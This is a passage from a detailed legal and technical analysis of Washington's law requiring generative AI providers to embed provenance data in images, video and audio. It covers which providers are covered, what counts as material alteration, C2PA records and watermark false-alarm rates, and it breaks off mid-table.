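ChatGPT is the clearest case. It makes images, OpenAI produces it, and consumers in Washington can use it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. That total may include other OpenAI products, but if only one in a thousand of these people made an image, that would still be 1.2 million users. ChatGPT would probably meet the user threshold even if the law counted only users in Washington. The state has about one in a thousand of the world's people, so an even spread would put 1.2 million of OpenAI's users there, and Americans probably use ChatGPT more than the world average.

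Google's Gemini also meets the threshold if users worldwide count, though by a smaller margin. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported on 11 August that the app had passed 1 billion monthly users, about a thousand times the threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also put the app above 1 billion in October, a gain of 350 million in a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. If only Washington users counted, Gemini would have about a million, almost exactly the threshold, assuming its users are spread evenly across the world's population. Only Google's own figures for the state could settle whether it qualifies on that count.

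Of the products named here, Midjourney, a subscription service for making images, is the one for which it matters most whether the law counts users worldwide or only those in Washington. People use it to make images, so text-only users don't complicate the count, but the total number of users is uncertain. Its server on Discord, the chat platform where the service began, has many millions of members, including people who joined once and never returned. Midjourney very likely has more than a million monthly users worldwide. It is much less likely to have a million in Washington, which would be about one resident in eight, so the company would probably not be covered if only users in the state counted.

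A consumer photo app might have 3 million monthly users but no model of its own, so it sends each request to another company's image model and displays the result. The model's maker could rely on section 3(2) because its contract with the app company is business-to-business licensing. The app company could argue that it produced an app, not the technology that generates the pictures. If both arguments succeeded, nobody would have to mark the app's pictures, even though it has three times the required number of users. A court could avoid that gap by treating the app and the model as one system, which the app company "otherwise produces" by putting it together. That is the more likely outcome, and it matches engineers' use of "system", but it isn't explicit in the act. The Senate removed earlier rules on licensing contracts that would have addressed this arrangement directly.

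It is even harder to say whether the law covers the developer of a downloadable open-weight image model. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it privately. The developer has certainly created something that consumers in Washington can obtain, but it is debatable whether a file of weights is a "system" before someone adds software to run it. The number of users is also uncertain, because a download count includes people who never ran the model and misses those who got a copy from a friend. The House rejected Penner's proposal to exclude from its version of the bill anyone who provides a model under an open-source licence with publicly available weights, but that vote doesn't show that the Senate's later definition covers them. A developer that also runs the model on its own website for the public is in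 a much clearer position, because it offers a complete system there and can count the people who use it.

An office program with a built-in image generator, sold only to companies for use by their staff, is outside the law. It isn't open to consumers for personal use, and section 3(2) also excludes the sales. This holds even if an employee uses it to make a birthday invitation. The answer is less certain when the maker also sells a home edition, as Microsoft does with its office software. The home edition is a consumer product, and if it has more than a million users of its own, its maker is a covered provider. If it has only 700,000, while 5 million office workers use the same generator through their employers, the result depends on whether the two editions are one system and whether business users count towards the million.

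## Which images, video and audio must be marked

Under section 2(1), a covered provider must include provenance data in images, video, audio and combinations of them that its system has "created or materially altered". An image of a ferry generated from a typed description is created content. A passenger's photograph of a real ferry with smoke added is altered content, which the provider must mark only if the alteration is material. Section 2(4) defines "materially altered", but its sentences are hard to reconcile, so whether many everyday edits count is open to argument.

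### Content the system creates

The act doesn't define "created". In ordinary use the word covers anything the system makes from scratch, including cartoons and short jingles. The California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), a bill that never became law, was narrower. Its marking duty would have applied only to makers of systems capable of producing content that could pass for real people, places or events.

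Creation and alteration can be hard to separate, because many generators respond to an editing request by producing a new picture that closely resembles the upload. A sensible test is whether the result is still recognisably the user's picture. If it is, the system altered the picture. A system that used the upload only as a style to copy created the result. If every picture generated from an editing request counted as created, a provider would have to mark a photograph that someone had merely asked the system to brighten, and the act's allowance for minor modifications would rarely apply. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

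The duty covers the system's output but not later works that people make from it. If a musician generates a drum loop and records a song over it in ordinary studio software, the provider has to mark the loop, but nobody has to mark the finished song. A watermark in the drums may still be readable in the song.

### Text, code and content from elsewhere

The law does not cover text or computer code. The original bill from Shavers and colleagues counted text generators as generative AI systems, but its duties also applied only to images, video and audio.

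Whether output needs a mark depends on its form. A chatbot's typed recipe needs no mark, but if the chatbot reads the recipe aloud in a synthetic voice, the result is audio. An infographic is an image even if it consists almost entirely of words. Charts are harder to classify. A chatbot asked for a bar chart may write a short program, run it and display the picture that the program draws. The act doesn't define "system", so the term could defensibly mean either the model, which wrote only code, or the whole chatbot, which produced an image.

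A provider also has no duty to find or mark AI content that came from somewhere else. For example, a user might generate a picture of an empty stadium with one company's system and upload it to a second company's system. The second company must mark the result if its system adds a crowd, but not if it only brightens the picture, even though the whole picture is synthetic. The Washington State Legislature's effect statement for Senator Liias's amendment describes data that shows whether content was altered "by AI", but the sentence Liias added refers only to the covered provider's own system. The law does not cover fakes made without AI.

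### Two tests for a material alteration

The House bill required a hidden mark only in content that a system had "created", although the mark had to name the system that "created or altered" the content. The Senate cut back most of the bill, but its environment committee's version broadened this requirement so that it clearly covered altered content too.

Section 2(4) defines a material alteration as "a significant change that substantially alters the data in content", such as the values that make up the pixels or the sound. The next sentence excludes minor modifications that don't cause "significant changes to the perceived content or meaning", which depends on what people see, hear and understand. Read literally, the exclusion only narrows the definition, so an edit that changes the meaning without substantially altering the data isn't a material alteration.

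The tests can lead to opposite results. Suppose a photograph of 12 million pixels shows a beach sign that reads "Not safe for swimming", and a user has an AI tool paint over the word "Not". The tool changes 12,000 pixels, 0.1% of the picture, and reverses the sign's meaning. If "substantially" refers to the amount of data changed, the provider doesn't have to mark the picture.

Suppose a user asks the tool to double the width of a photograph of a vase by adding more of the white wall behind it. The tool generates half the pixels in the new picture, but a viewer learns nothing different about the vase. The edit meets the data test, so the provider must mark it unless it is a "minor" modification, which it probably is. The act's examples of minor modifications include changes to brightness and colour, which can alter every pixel in a picture, so "minor" must describe the effect on a viewer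 rather than the amount of data changed.

The beach sign is more troubling because the edit could get someone hurt. "Substantially" can refer to importance as well as quantity, and the pixels that formed "Not" were the most important in the picture. A court would probably accept that reading and require a mark, but a literal reading based on quantity is also reasonable. The House bill included a finding that provenance data would improve the public's ability to assess the accuracy and authenticity of synthetic content. That finding could have helped, but the enacted law has no statement of purpose.

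In some of these cases, whether the image must be marked may depend on how the tool edits it. A generator that redraws the whole photograph to remove one word from a sign will change most of the pixels slightly, which makes the data test easier to meet. A tool that repaints only the selected patch leaves the rest unchanged. It would be odd if only the first tool's maker had to mark the edited photograph.

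### The listed minor modifications

The meaning test closely resembles a phrase in California's failed bill. That bill treated a camera or microphone recording as "nonsynthetic" if it had only minor modifications, such as changes to brightness or the removal of background noise. Washington's law applies similar wording to edits by generative AI and gives more examples. Most of these are standard commands in photo software, but nearly all can change the meaning of a picture or recording in some circumstances.

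| Listed modification | What it does | A case that could change the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to brightness, contrast or colour; saturating | Adjusts light and colour values | Turning clear river water brown |
| Sharpening; denoising | Makes edges crisper or removes grain | Inventing a readable number plate from a blur |
| Applying filters | Applies an effect to the picture | Making a healthy face look ill |
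| Resizing; scaling; resampling | Changes the dimensions, or the number of pixels or sound samples | Stretching a picture so that a person looks much heavier |
| Cropping | Cuts away the edges | Removing one side of a fight |
| Format conversions | Saves the content as another type of file | Hardly any |
| Removal of background noise in audio | Reduces hum, wind or chatter | Removing a crowd's boos from a speech |

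The exclusion covers minor modifications "that do not lead to" significant changes in perceived content or meaning, so a listed edit is not exempt if it causes such a change, as removing the boos from a recording of a speech does. A provider could argue that legislators listed these edits because they considered them harmless, and that the list is of little use if someone must study the effect of each edit. That reading would be easier to follow, but it treats "that do not lead to" as a description of the listed edits rather than a condition they must meet.

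The act also doesn't specify whose perception counts, or how to treat a series of edits. A user might ask a chatbot to brighten a photograph, crop it, and then deepen the sky until noon looks like dusk. Each edit may be minor. The sensible approach is to compare the final picture with the upload, because the final picture is what other people will see.

No company can have staff judge the meaning of millions of edits a day. The easiest policy is to mark everything the system produces, and the act does not forbid this. But then a photographer who uses an AI tool to remove grain, for example, gets back a genuine photograph with an AI mark. A well-designed record can reduce this problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* explains that records under the C2PA specification have a field that distinguishes recordings made with a camera or microphone, AI-generated content and a combination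 of the two.

### The deletion of "but are not limited to"

The environment committee's text began the list with "Minor modifications include, but are not limited to". The Ways and Means text, which became law with Liias's addition, lists the same edits but begins with "Minor modifications include".

The deletion arguably closed the list. Legislators removed open-ended wording from it but kept "including, but not limited to" in section 5(1), on video games and online shopping. Washington courts compare successive drafts and could treat the difference as deliberate.

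The case for an open list is stronger. "Include" ordinarily introduces examples, while "means" introduces a complete definition. Section 2(4) uses "means" for "materially altered" but "include" for minor modifications. The contrast with section 5(1) carries less weight because Ways and Means took that section's wording from the House bill, so the two passages came from different drafts and perhaps nobody compared them. The amendment's effect statement doesn't mention the deletion, but this proves little either way because the statement mostly describes changes from the House bill, which had no such list.

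Even a closed list would not make every unlisted edit material. Rotating a photograph and removing red-eye aren't on the list, but it would be hard to call either a significant change that substantially alters the data. The deletion matters most for an edit that changes a lot of data but has little effect on meaning, such as the extra white wall. Its maker could have relied on the deleted words, which expressly allowed for other examples, but now has to argue that the edit resembles those on the list.

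### Removing people, changing backgrounds and retouching faces

The European Union's AI Act also requires marks, with an exception for systems that don't substantially alter the data a user supplies or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply that exception to many common edits. The guidelines aren't binding in Europe or Washington, but they are useful because the two laws' tests are so similar.

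Removing a person from a photograph usually changes its perceived content, since the viewer no longer sees somebody who was there. Washington's wording is "content or meaning", so changing either one takes the edit outside the exclusion. Deleting a minister from a picture of a cabinet meeting plainly needs a mark. Deleting a distant stranger from a beach photograph is less clear, because the change may not be "significant" and may affect very few pixels. The European Commission requires a mark when removing a person changes the picture's "meaning and substance". The law firm Covington, describing the Commission's earlier draft, listed object removal as needing a mark without that condition. It also listed converting black-and-white images to colour, which the final guidelines exempt. Companies in Washington should expect disagreement too, given that European officials changed their position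 on colourised photographs within months.

If a user replaces the kitchen behind them in a selfie with the summit of Mount Rainier, the provider must mark the image, because the system has changed most of the data and misleads viewers about where the person was. Blurring the kitchen is probably exempt as a filter. Replacing it with plain grey falls between these cases. The Commission treats deleting a background as a minor edit, and a Washington provider could argue the same for an ordinary portrait, but not for a picture offered as evidence of where somebody was.

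It is unclear whether "applying filters", one of the listed edits, includes AI style filters. App makers use the word "filter" both for traditional tools that adjust the existing pixels by a fixed rule, for example to give a photograph a warmer tint, and for AI tools that turn a family photograph into a watercolour by redrawing everyone in it. The other listed edits are mostly technical adjustments, which suggests that the phrase refers to the traditional kind. Marking the watercolour is the safer course, because the system has replaced nearly all the data and the act doesn't require deception, though a provider could argue that the picture shows the same people doing the same things and fools nobody. The argument for an exemption is very weak if the filter makes a person look 40 years older.

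Removing a pimple from a face is almost certainly a minor edit, but reshaping the jaw can make someone look like a different person. Changing a person's skin colour is literally a change to "color", so a provider that treated the list as an automatic exemption would leave the image unmarked. The Commission lists skin colour changes among those that require a mark, and Washington's meaning test probably requires one too.

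A misleading crop is the hardest of these cases for a provider. Suppose a photograph shows a police officer reaching towards a man with a knife, and the user asks the system to crop out the knife. Cropping is on the list, but this crop completely changes the picture's meaning, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. The crop may also delete half the data. But every remaining pixel is authentic, and software often cannot detect which part of a scene is essential to its meaning. The provider's best defence is that the duty applies only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable". If the user crops the photograph by hand in ordinary software, the law doesn't apply.

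### Cloned voices, dubbing and live translation

Voice cloning usually falls under "created", because the system produces a new recording from a script and a sample of somebody's voice. The sample serves only as a model, so the list of minor modifications doesn't apply. If the user records a speech and has the system make it sound like the governor, the system has altered an existing recording. Listeners now hear a different speaker, which is a significant change to the perceived content.

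The act makes no exception for people who have lost their speech to illness and use a synthetic copy of their own voice. The Commission exempts such voices when they only convey what the person wants to say, but in Washington a covered provider would have to mark the audio to the extent reasonable. House witnesses warned that the bill could have unintended consequences for accessibility, according to the Washington State Legislature's report.

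An AI system might dub a video by replacing a Spanish speaker's voice with English and adjusting the lips to match. The new voice track is created audio. The lip changes may affect only a small part of each frame, but viewers see and hear the person speaking a language that the person did not speak in the original. Even an accurate translation changes the perceived content in this way, so the provider should mark the video.

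The law has no exemption for live translation, but an earlier version of the bill did. On 13 February 2026 the House adopted Volz's amendment, which exempted "real-time translation of text or speech" from the visible and hidden disclosures. The exemption mattered only for speech, since the bill never required marks in text. The Senate environment committee's replacement text omitted it. Ways and Means later restored the House's exemption for games and online shopping, but not the one for translation. Senators may have rejected the translation exemption, or they may have dropped it only because they removed the disclosure section the House had attached it to.

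As enacted, the law covers a popular app that translates a caller's Korean into synthetic English speech, because the app creates audio. During a call there may be no file to hold metadata, and adding a watermark to the sound could cause a delay. The app's maker could argue that marking live speech isn't commercially or technically reasonable. That argument is much weaker if the app also lets users save the translated speech, because the maker could then add provenance data to the saved file.

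## What provenance data a provider must embed

When a covered provider has to mark a picture or recording, section 2 of the act imposes three duties:

- **Inclusion:** the provider must put provenance data in the content or its metadata "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable".
- **Assessment:** the data "must allow a user to assess" whether the provider's own system created or materially altered the content.
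- **Durability:** the provider must use "commercially and technically reasonable methods" to make the data difficult to remove or tamper with.

The inclusion and assessment duties are in section 2(1), and the durability duty is in section 2(2). The act's safe harbour, which treats following a specified practice as compliance, covers only section 2(2).

A mark can meet one duty and fail another. Suppose a chatbot called Heron puts a watermark in every picture it makes. The watermark survives almost any edit, but only Heron's maker has software that can read it, so nobody outside the company can use it to assess a picture. Anyone could read a line of plain text in the metadata, such as "Made with Heron", but they could also delete it.

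### No required fields and no visible label

The act does not list the facts that the data must contain. The House bill did, including the provider's name and the system's version number, and California's law has a similar list. Under Washington's definition, provenance data only has to be intended to verify the content's authenticity, origin "or" history of modification, so data about origin alone is enough.

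The assessment duty still sets a minimum. A tag reading "AI-generated" wouldn't let anyone assess whether Heron or a rival made the picture, so the data must identify the provider's system, either by name or through a pattern that software can recognise as Heron's. The data doesn't have to show whether the content was created or altered. For the photograph of the ferry with added smoke, a signal that identified only Heron would comply without showing viewers that the ferry was real.

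A visible label is optional and may not be sufficient. Axios reported that a watermark placed on an image could meet the requirement. A caption is arguably data embedded in the content, and viewers can read it without software. But anyone can crop it out, so a provider that relied on captions alone would struggle to meet the durability requirement.

Section 4(1) voids any waiver of the act's provisions, so Heron's maker couldn't sell a premium plan whose customers consent to pictures without provenance data.

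### What "commercially and technically reasonable" means

The phrase appears in two duties and has a different effect in each. In the inclusion duty, it limits how much a provider must do. If Heron's maker can reasonably mark saved recordings but not live speech, it still has to mark the recordings. In the durability duty, the phrase describes the methods. The provider has to make a reasonable effort, and an expert's success in removing a mark doesn't by itself prove a violation.

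Marking must be both commercially and technically reasonable, so a provider can object on either ground, for example that an effective watermark costs too much or that a cheap one spoils the sound. The act doesn't define these terms or direct any agency to write rules about them, so courts would have to interpret them if the attorney general sues.

A New York law on a different subject sets a closely comparable standard. The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) requires social media companies to use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to check users' ages before showing them certain personalised feeds. It directs the state's attorney general to consider a platform's size, finances and technical ability, the cost and effectiveness of the available techniques, common industry practice, and the effect on users. A Washington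 court could sensibly consider the same factors, but it is not obliged to.

New York's attorney general has treated voluntary adoption as evidence that a method is feasible. The office wrote that the voluntary adoption of age checks by Instagram and other platforms "demonstrates the technical and financial feasibility" of such checks for those platforms, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The same reasoning would weaken a large AI company's claim that it could not mark images if its competitors were doing so, and would weaken it further if the company already marked them elsewhere. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that California's marking law took effect at the start of August 2026, which is six months before Washington's.

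The reverse argument, that nobody else in the industry marks a certain kind of content, is weaker than it sounds because Washington judges can find a whole profession's custom unreasonable. The state's supreme court did so in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), when it held eye specialists negligent for not giving a young patient a cheap, harmless glaucoma test, even though their profession didn't routinely test people under 40. *Helling* was a malpractice case, though, and didn't interpret a statute.

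Buying a respected product may not be enough either. *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) concerned a rule that banks' security procedures be "commercially reasonable". A federal appeals court found one bank's procedures unreasonable after thieves withdrew more than half a million dollars from a builder's account. The bank used a well-known security system, but it set the system to ask for the customer's secret answers on nearly every transfer, which gave thieves more chances to capture them, and its staff didn't act on the system's warnings. By analogy, a company that licensed a good watermark but ran it too faintly to survive ordinary compression would have a poor defence.

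### The evidence a provider would offer

A provider defending its choices would probably start with cost. If a watermark adds a hundredth of a cent to each picture, a service that makes 50 million pictures a day would pay $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. That is little for a company with billions in revenue. A student whose free generator makes a million pictures a day would pay about $36,000 a year. The act covers both, so the word "commercially" is the student's main protection. The student might reasonably omit the watermark, but not a metadata record that free software could add for much less.

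The provider would also offer test results showing how the mark affects quality and speed, and how often it survives compression, resizing and screenshots. Summit Law advises companies to evaluate the feasible options for embedding data before the law takes effect. A dated record of the options a company tried, and why it rejected some, would be more persuasive than one its lawyers assembled after a complaint.

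New York's final age-check rules show how demanding a regulator can be about such evidence. *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark for Age* (ZwillGen, 2026) explains that the rules set maximum error rates, such as 1% for wrongly classifying children aged 8 to 13 as adults, but don't prescribe a technology. An accredited outside body must test each method every year, and companies must keep the results for at least ten years. The legal blog Inside Privacy adds that companies must also keep monthly figures for each method, including how many users it rejected for trying to get around it. Washington requires none of this, but comparable records would strengthen a provider's position.

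But a single survival rate can mislead. New York requires age checks to detect 98% of attempts to evade them, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* objects that such a figure is meaningful only for a specific set of evasion techniques. Watermark tests have the same weakness. If 980 of 1,000 test edits are light compression and 20 are screenshots, a watermark that fails on every screenshot can still score 98%.

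### The assessment duty has no such qualifier

The act's sentence on what users must be able to assess does not mention reasonableness. Legislative staff summarised it differently in two reports. The final House report combines it with the inclusion duty in one sentence that opens with the "reasonable" phrase, so the phrase seems to apply to both. The Senate report, like the act, puts it in a separate sentence without that qualifier. Staff wrote in both reports that their analysis is not a statement of legislative intent, and the act's wording supports the Senate version.

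The unqualified sentence still depends on the qualified one, because "the provenance data" means the data that the provider has to include. If marking a live call isn't reasonable, there is no data for a user to assess. But if Heron's maker can reasonably mark a picture, it can't use expense to excuse an unreadable mark. Nor could it convincingly argue, for a saved picture, that the only reasonable marks are unreadable ones and that it therefore has no duty to include anything. That would be its best reply, but free public software can already read C2PA records.

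It is also unclear who "a user" is. The term should include a person who comes across the picture online, because in the House bill, from which the wording came, "a user" was anyone who submitted a file to the detection tool. Elsewhere the act refers to the "monthly users" of an AI system, but the duty would be almost useless if it protected only them, since people who asked Heron for a picture already know where it came from. The data probably doesn't have to give a user certainty, because the verb is only "assess."

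### Does the law require a detection tool?

No provision of the act orders a provider to supply a detection tool, but the assessment duty arguably makes one necessary. A mark that nobody can read doesn't let a user assess anything, and a person can't see a hidden watermark without software. Senator Liias's amendment added the assessment sentence after the Ways and Means Committee had approved a text that didn't require a tool. On this argument, the sentence must have been meant to add something to the inclusion duty, and it would add nothing if a secret watermark satisfied it.

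The main argument against inferring a duty to build a tool is the bill's history. The Senate removed the House bill's tool requirement, and Liias's floor amendment didn't restore it. The Legislature's effect statement for that amendment doesn't mention a tool. The act also lacks the House bill's rules for one, such as free access, uploads by link and limits on keeping people's files. It would be strange for a court to infer that duty and then have to invent the tool's price and privacy rules.

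According to Washington Retail, the final text also came out of negotiations with business groups. This makes a hidden tool requirement less plausible, though it is weaker evidence because private understandings don't change what a statute means.

The act requires provenance data to be readable but leaves open who supplies the software to read it. A provider that uses the C2PA specification can rely on public software made by others. A provider whose only mark is a proprietary watermark can't, so in practice it must give the public something like a detection tool. The act doesn't dictate the tool's form, so the provider could run a checking page, let an independent service run one, or publish software that reads the mark.

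| What the provider embeds | Inclusion | Assessment | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA record only | Met | Met with public software, at least while the record stays with the file | Met through the safe harbour |
| Proprietary watermark, no public reader | Met | Probably not met | Depends on the provider's evidence |
| Proprietary watermark with a public reader | Met | Met | Depends on the provider's evidence |
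| C2PA record and a proprietary watermark with no public reader | Met | Met through the record | Met through the safe harbour |

A company using the combination in the last row would have a durable mark that only its own staff could read and a public record that is easier to lose. If that record were lost, only the company could still identify the picture.

Axios, Sanford and the city guide Secret Seattle wrongly listed a detection tool among the duties, and Secret Seattle used nearly the same words as Axios. The Senate amendment had removed the tool and added the phrase "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". The Axios article, from April 2026, quoted that phrase, so it combined the enacted wording with a duty from the House bill. The day after the signing, Nickelsburg correctly wrote that AI changes would have to be traceable through watermarks or metadata.

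The error could lead a company to build a tool that Washington doesn't require, or a parent to look for a checking page that providers have no duty to offer.

### The safe harbour for common standards

Under section 2(2), using "a commonly supported technical standard for watermarking or metadata" counts as compliance with the durability duty. The act's only example is the C2PA specification. Because the act says "or", a provider that uses a metadata standard doesn't also need a watermark.

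Many websites strip metadata when people upload pictures. If Heron attaches a C2PA record and a social network deletes it, Heron's maker has still complied with the durability duty under the act's wording. The Washington State Legislature's second substitute protected providers only if they had taken reasonable steps to preserve their marks. The enacted safe harbour has no such condition, so a provider could qualify even if it knew that most of its records disappear on upload.

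The attorney general might try to get around the safe harbour through the assessment duty, which it doesn't cover. Most people see a picture after somebody has posted it, so a record that doesn't survive posting arguably doesn't let them assess anything. This argument fits the law's purpose well, but it would leave the safe harbour with little effect, since a provider could use the standard named in the act and still be liable because that standard's metadata is easy to remove. A court would more likely consider the record's survival under section 2(2) and judge the assessment duty by the file that left the provider's system. The provider would then not be liable, even if viewers of the posted picture had no record to check.

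The act doesn't define "commonly supported". A standard apparently doesn't need government approval, since the act names one that a private coalition wrote. Penner's rejected amendment would have made providers wait for a final federal standard. A company's own watermark less clearly qualifies. If no other company's software supports it, it isn't a common standard, however many pictures carry it.

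It is less clear whether older metadata standards qualify for the safe harbour. Photo agencies and editing programs have long supported the IPTC standard, which includes a field for recording that a picture came from a generative model. Such fields usually have no digital signature, so anyone can change them without leaving a trace. Under a literal reading of the act, IPTC qualifies because it is a commonly supported metadata standard. A court could hold that "such as" limits the safe harbour to standards with protection similar to C2PA's, but the act contains no security test.

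The law does not name a version of the C2PA specification or provide for what happens if someone finds a serious flaw in it. But a provider must at least "use" the standard, and it might fail that condition if it signed its records incorrectly, causing public software to reject them.

The safe harbour gives companies certainty but weakens their incentive to do more than it requires. A provider that adds a hard-to-remove watermark to its C2PA records gains nothing under section 2(2), because the records already make it compliant.

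### Personal information

Under section 2(3), a provider does not have to include "any information relating to an identified or reasonably identifiable individual". Heron's data can show that Heron made a picture without showing who asked for it. The protection covers a name, an account number or a typed request that mentions a neighbour. It also covers providers themselves, so a student who runs a popular generator alone can identify the system without giving a personal name.

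But this subsection limits only what the state can demand, not what personal information a company can choose to add. The House bill allowed such information in the hidden mark only if the user had "affirmatively chosen" to add it, but the Senate removed that rule. Heron's maker could therefore put an account name in the metadata of every picture without breaching this act, although other privacy laws might forbid it. The name could identify someone who posts anonymous satire about an employer.

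Identifying numbers pose a less obvious risk. A stranger can't trace a random number in a file to a person, but the company may keep a log that links it to an account. If so, the number arguably relates to an identifiable person, and section 2(3) would bar the state from requiring it. The company could still include it voluntarily, and a court order for the log might then reveal who made the picture.

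### Trade secrets

Under section 3(1), the law does not require a provider to disclose a trade secret, or confidential or proprietary information "about the design or use" of an AI system. This matters most for watermarks, because companies have a security reason as well as a commercial one to keep their methods private. Someone with the detection software can alter a picture repeatedly until the software no longer finds the watermark.

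Heron's maker can therefore refuse to publish its watermark's design or the secret key that locates the pattern. It can't use the same clause to justify a mark that nobody outside the company can read, because a page that checks for the mark and returns "yes" or "no" reveals neither the design nor the key. An attacker could still send the page thousands of altered copies. The House bill let providers restrict access to their tools in response to demonstrable security risks, and the enacted law doesn't stop a company from setting similar limits on a page it offers voluntarily.

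The words "or use" could cause trouble if a company read them very broadly. Heron's maker might claim that a picture's origin is confidential information about how somebody used its system. A court would almost certainly reject that reading because it would defeat the assessment duty for every picture. A narrower claim, such as that a version number would reveal an unannounced model, is more plausible, but the provider would rarely need to make it because the law doesn't require version numbers.

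## How metadata and watermarks work, and whether viewers see them

Metadata can hold a detailed history of a picture but is easy to lose, while a watermark usually lasts longer but holds much less information. OpenAI and Google now use both on many of their images, though a person scrolling past one may see no sign of either.

### Making and checking a C2PA record

The C2PA specification calls its record a "manifest", a term unrelated to the "manifest disclosure" in the House bill. The record's public name is Content Credentials. The steps below follow version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) dated 5 January.

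Suppose the ferry passenger's phone and the image generator both support the standard. After the generator adds the smoke, its software builds the record as follows:

1. It writes a set of statements, which the specification calls assertions. One lists what happened to the picture and identifies the editor as an AI system. Another names the original photograph as an "ingredient", and the software copies in the phone's own record.
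2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the finished picture, a number at least 256 bits long that comes out differently if even one pixel changes. The hash goes into the record too and ties it to this picture and no other.
3. It gathers references to all the statements into a "claim" and signs the claim with the company's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
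4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is.
5. It embeds the whole record in the file or stores it in an online repository.

A viewer needs software that supports the standard to read the record. The software sorts records into three levels. A record is "well-formed" if its contents follow the specification's rules. It is "valid" if, also, nobody has changed it since the signing, the signature matches the key, and the certificate was in date and not revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority that the software accepts, such as one on the list that C2PA maintains. The software separately recomputes the picture's hash, so a good record attached to the wrong picture fails.

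Version 2.3 also added support for live video, including a method that puts a record in each segment of the stream. At least for broadcasts, this weakens the argument that metadata is useless without a finished file, but it doesn't give the maker of a live translation app an obvious way to mark an ordinary phone call.

### What a valid record proves

A trusted record on an unaltered picture is strong evidence that a particular company's software made these statements about the picture, but it is not evidence that the statements are true. C2PA's explainer says the check covers whether the information is well-formed, untampered and from a trusted signer, not whether it is "true". A company could sign a false account of how it made a picture, and the signature would still pass the check. Someone could also sign with a homemade certificate, so it matters whether a record is "trusted" or only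 "valid".

A viewer of the ferry picture can check the generator's record against the altered picture but can't check the phone's record against the original photograph, because the file usually doesn't contain the original's data. The generator's software did that check when the passenger uploaded the photograph, and it recorded the result. The viewer therefore relies on the generator's maker for the claim that a real camera took the original.

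A picture's recorded history can also have gaps. If somebody edits the ferry picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the hash no longer matches, and software that checks the record reports a failure even if the edit was innocent. If somebody then opens the picture in a program that does support C2PA, that program can sign a new record, and its signer implicitly vouches for the undocumented edit.

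The explainer's answer to whether people should distrust media without a record begins "Maybe." Adding a record is optional under the standard, and C2PA acknowledges that people can remove the metadata.

C2PA's remedy for lost records is a "soft binding", which lets software find a copy of the record in an online repository. A soft binding can be a watermark that holds a reference to the record, or a fingerprint, a compact description that software computes from the picture and looks up in a database, much as a song-recognition app does. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counts 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints on the official list of methods in September 2026. A provider relying on a soft binding would have to choose among these 53 methods, and neither the standard nor European law sets a minimum performance.

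### How an invisible watermark works

Google's SynthID is the most widely used watermarking system with a detailed public description, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). It consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns one that looks the same but contains the mark. The decoder takes any picture and tries to read the mark without the original for comparison.

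Engineers train the encoder and decoder together. They penalise the encoder for visible changes to the picture, and both networks for errors in reading the mark. Before the decoder reads the encoder's pictures, the engineers put them through everyday changes such as compression and resizing. The mark can also hold a string of bits, called the payload, which might identify the company or the model. After training, the engineers choose a threshold that the decoder's output for a picture must pass before the software reports a watermark.

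SynthID marks finished pictures, so Google can use one system for all its generators and replace a generator without changing the watermark. Other methods build the mark into the generator. One of these is Stable Signature, which has a 48-bit payload according to *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks. It alters the last stage of an image model so that every picture comes out marked. This suits developers of downloadable models, who can't add the mark on their own servers after a picture is generated, but the person who downloads the model then controls the software that does the marking.

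A watermark has to be invisible, survive handling and hold enough bits, and improving one of these usually worsens another. Gowal and colleagues relied on people rather than formulas to judge visibility. In their internal studies, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and guessed which was marked. The team usually aimed for a score within ten percentage points of 50%, the score expected from pure guessing. The team members were demanding judges because they had learned what earlier marks looked like.

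Black-and-white photographs, sparse drawings and logos with a few flat colours are hard to watermark invisibly because they have little detail to hide a watermark in. Gowal and colleagues note that leaving some content unmarked can improve the trade-off significantly. Washington's act has no exception for logos. A provider could reasonably argue that an invisible watermark would spoil a logo, but it could still attach a metadata record, which doesn't change the pixels.

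### The false-alarm sum

Suppose the maker of Heron, a hypothetical chatbot, puts the same 48-bit string in all its pictures. The decoder returns 48 bits for any picture, even a holiday snapshot that Heron didn't make. If the snapshot's bits behave like coin tosses, each has a one-in-two chance of matching Heron's string, so about 24 will typically match. The software will mistake a snapshot for one of Heron's if enough bits match by chance, so it matters how often that happens.

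There are 2^48 possible results, about 281 trillion, and all are equally likely. One matches Heron's string in all 48 places. Another 48 match in 47 places, because the single mismatch can be in any position, and 1,128 match in 46. The counts rise to 73,629,072 for exactly 41 places, and together they total 87,825,941. Dividing this total by 2^48 gives 0.00000031, so an unmarked picture matches in 41 or more places about 3 times in 10 million.

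The general formula, which *CLaW* (2026) uses for another watermark, applies to any payload of K bits and any threshold m:

chance of a false alarm = [C(K, m) + C(K, m+1) + … + C(K, K)] / 2^K

C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of K. The threshold is easy to misapply by one. For example, *FreqMark* (2024) gives about 5 in 100 million for 48 bits and a threshold of 41, but that is the chance of 42 or more matches.

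As the table shows, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more of Heron's own pictures. The last column assumes that ordinary handling has damaged a marked picture, so the decoder reads each bit correctly only 90% of the time.

| Matches needed, out of 48 | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Damaged Heron pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | About 359,000 | 0.06% |
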